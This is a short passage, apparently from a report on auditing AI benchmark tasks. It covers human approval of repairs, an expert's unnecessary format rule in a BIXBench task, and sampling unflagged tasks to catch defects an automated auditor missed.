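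Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each repair, since a repair can change what a task measures. People make mistakes too. In one BIXBench task, an expert added a required number format even though the judging model already accepted either format. Reviewers who see only an auditor's findings cannot find the defects it missed. They can find some of these by also checking a sample of unflagged tasks, as Shi and colleagues did with MCP tools.
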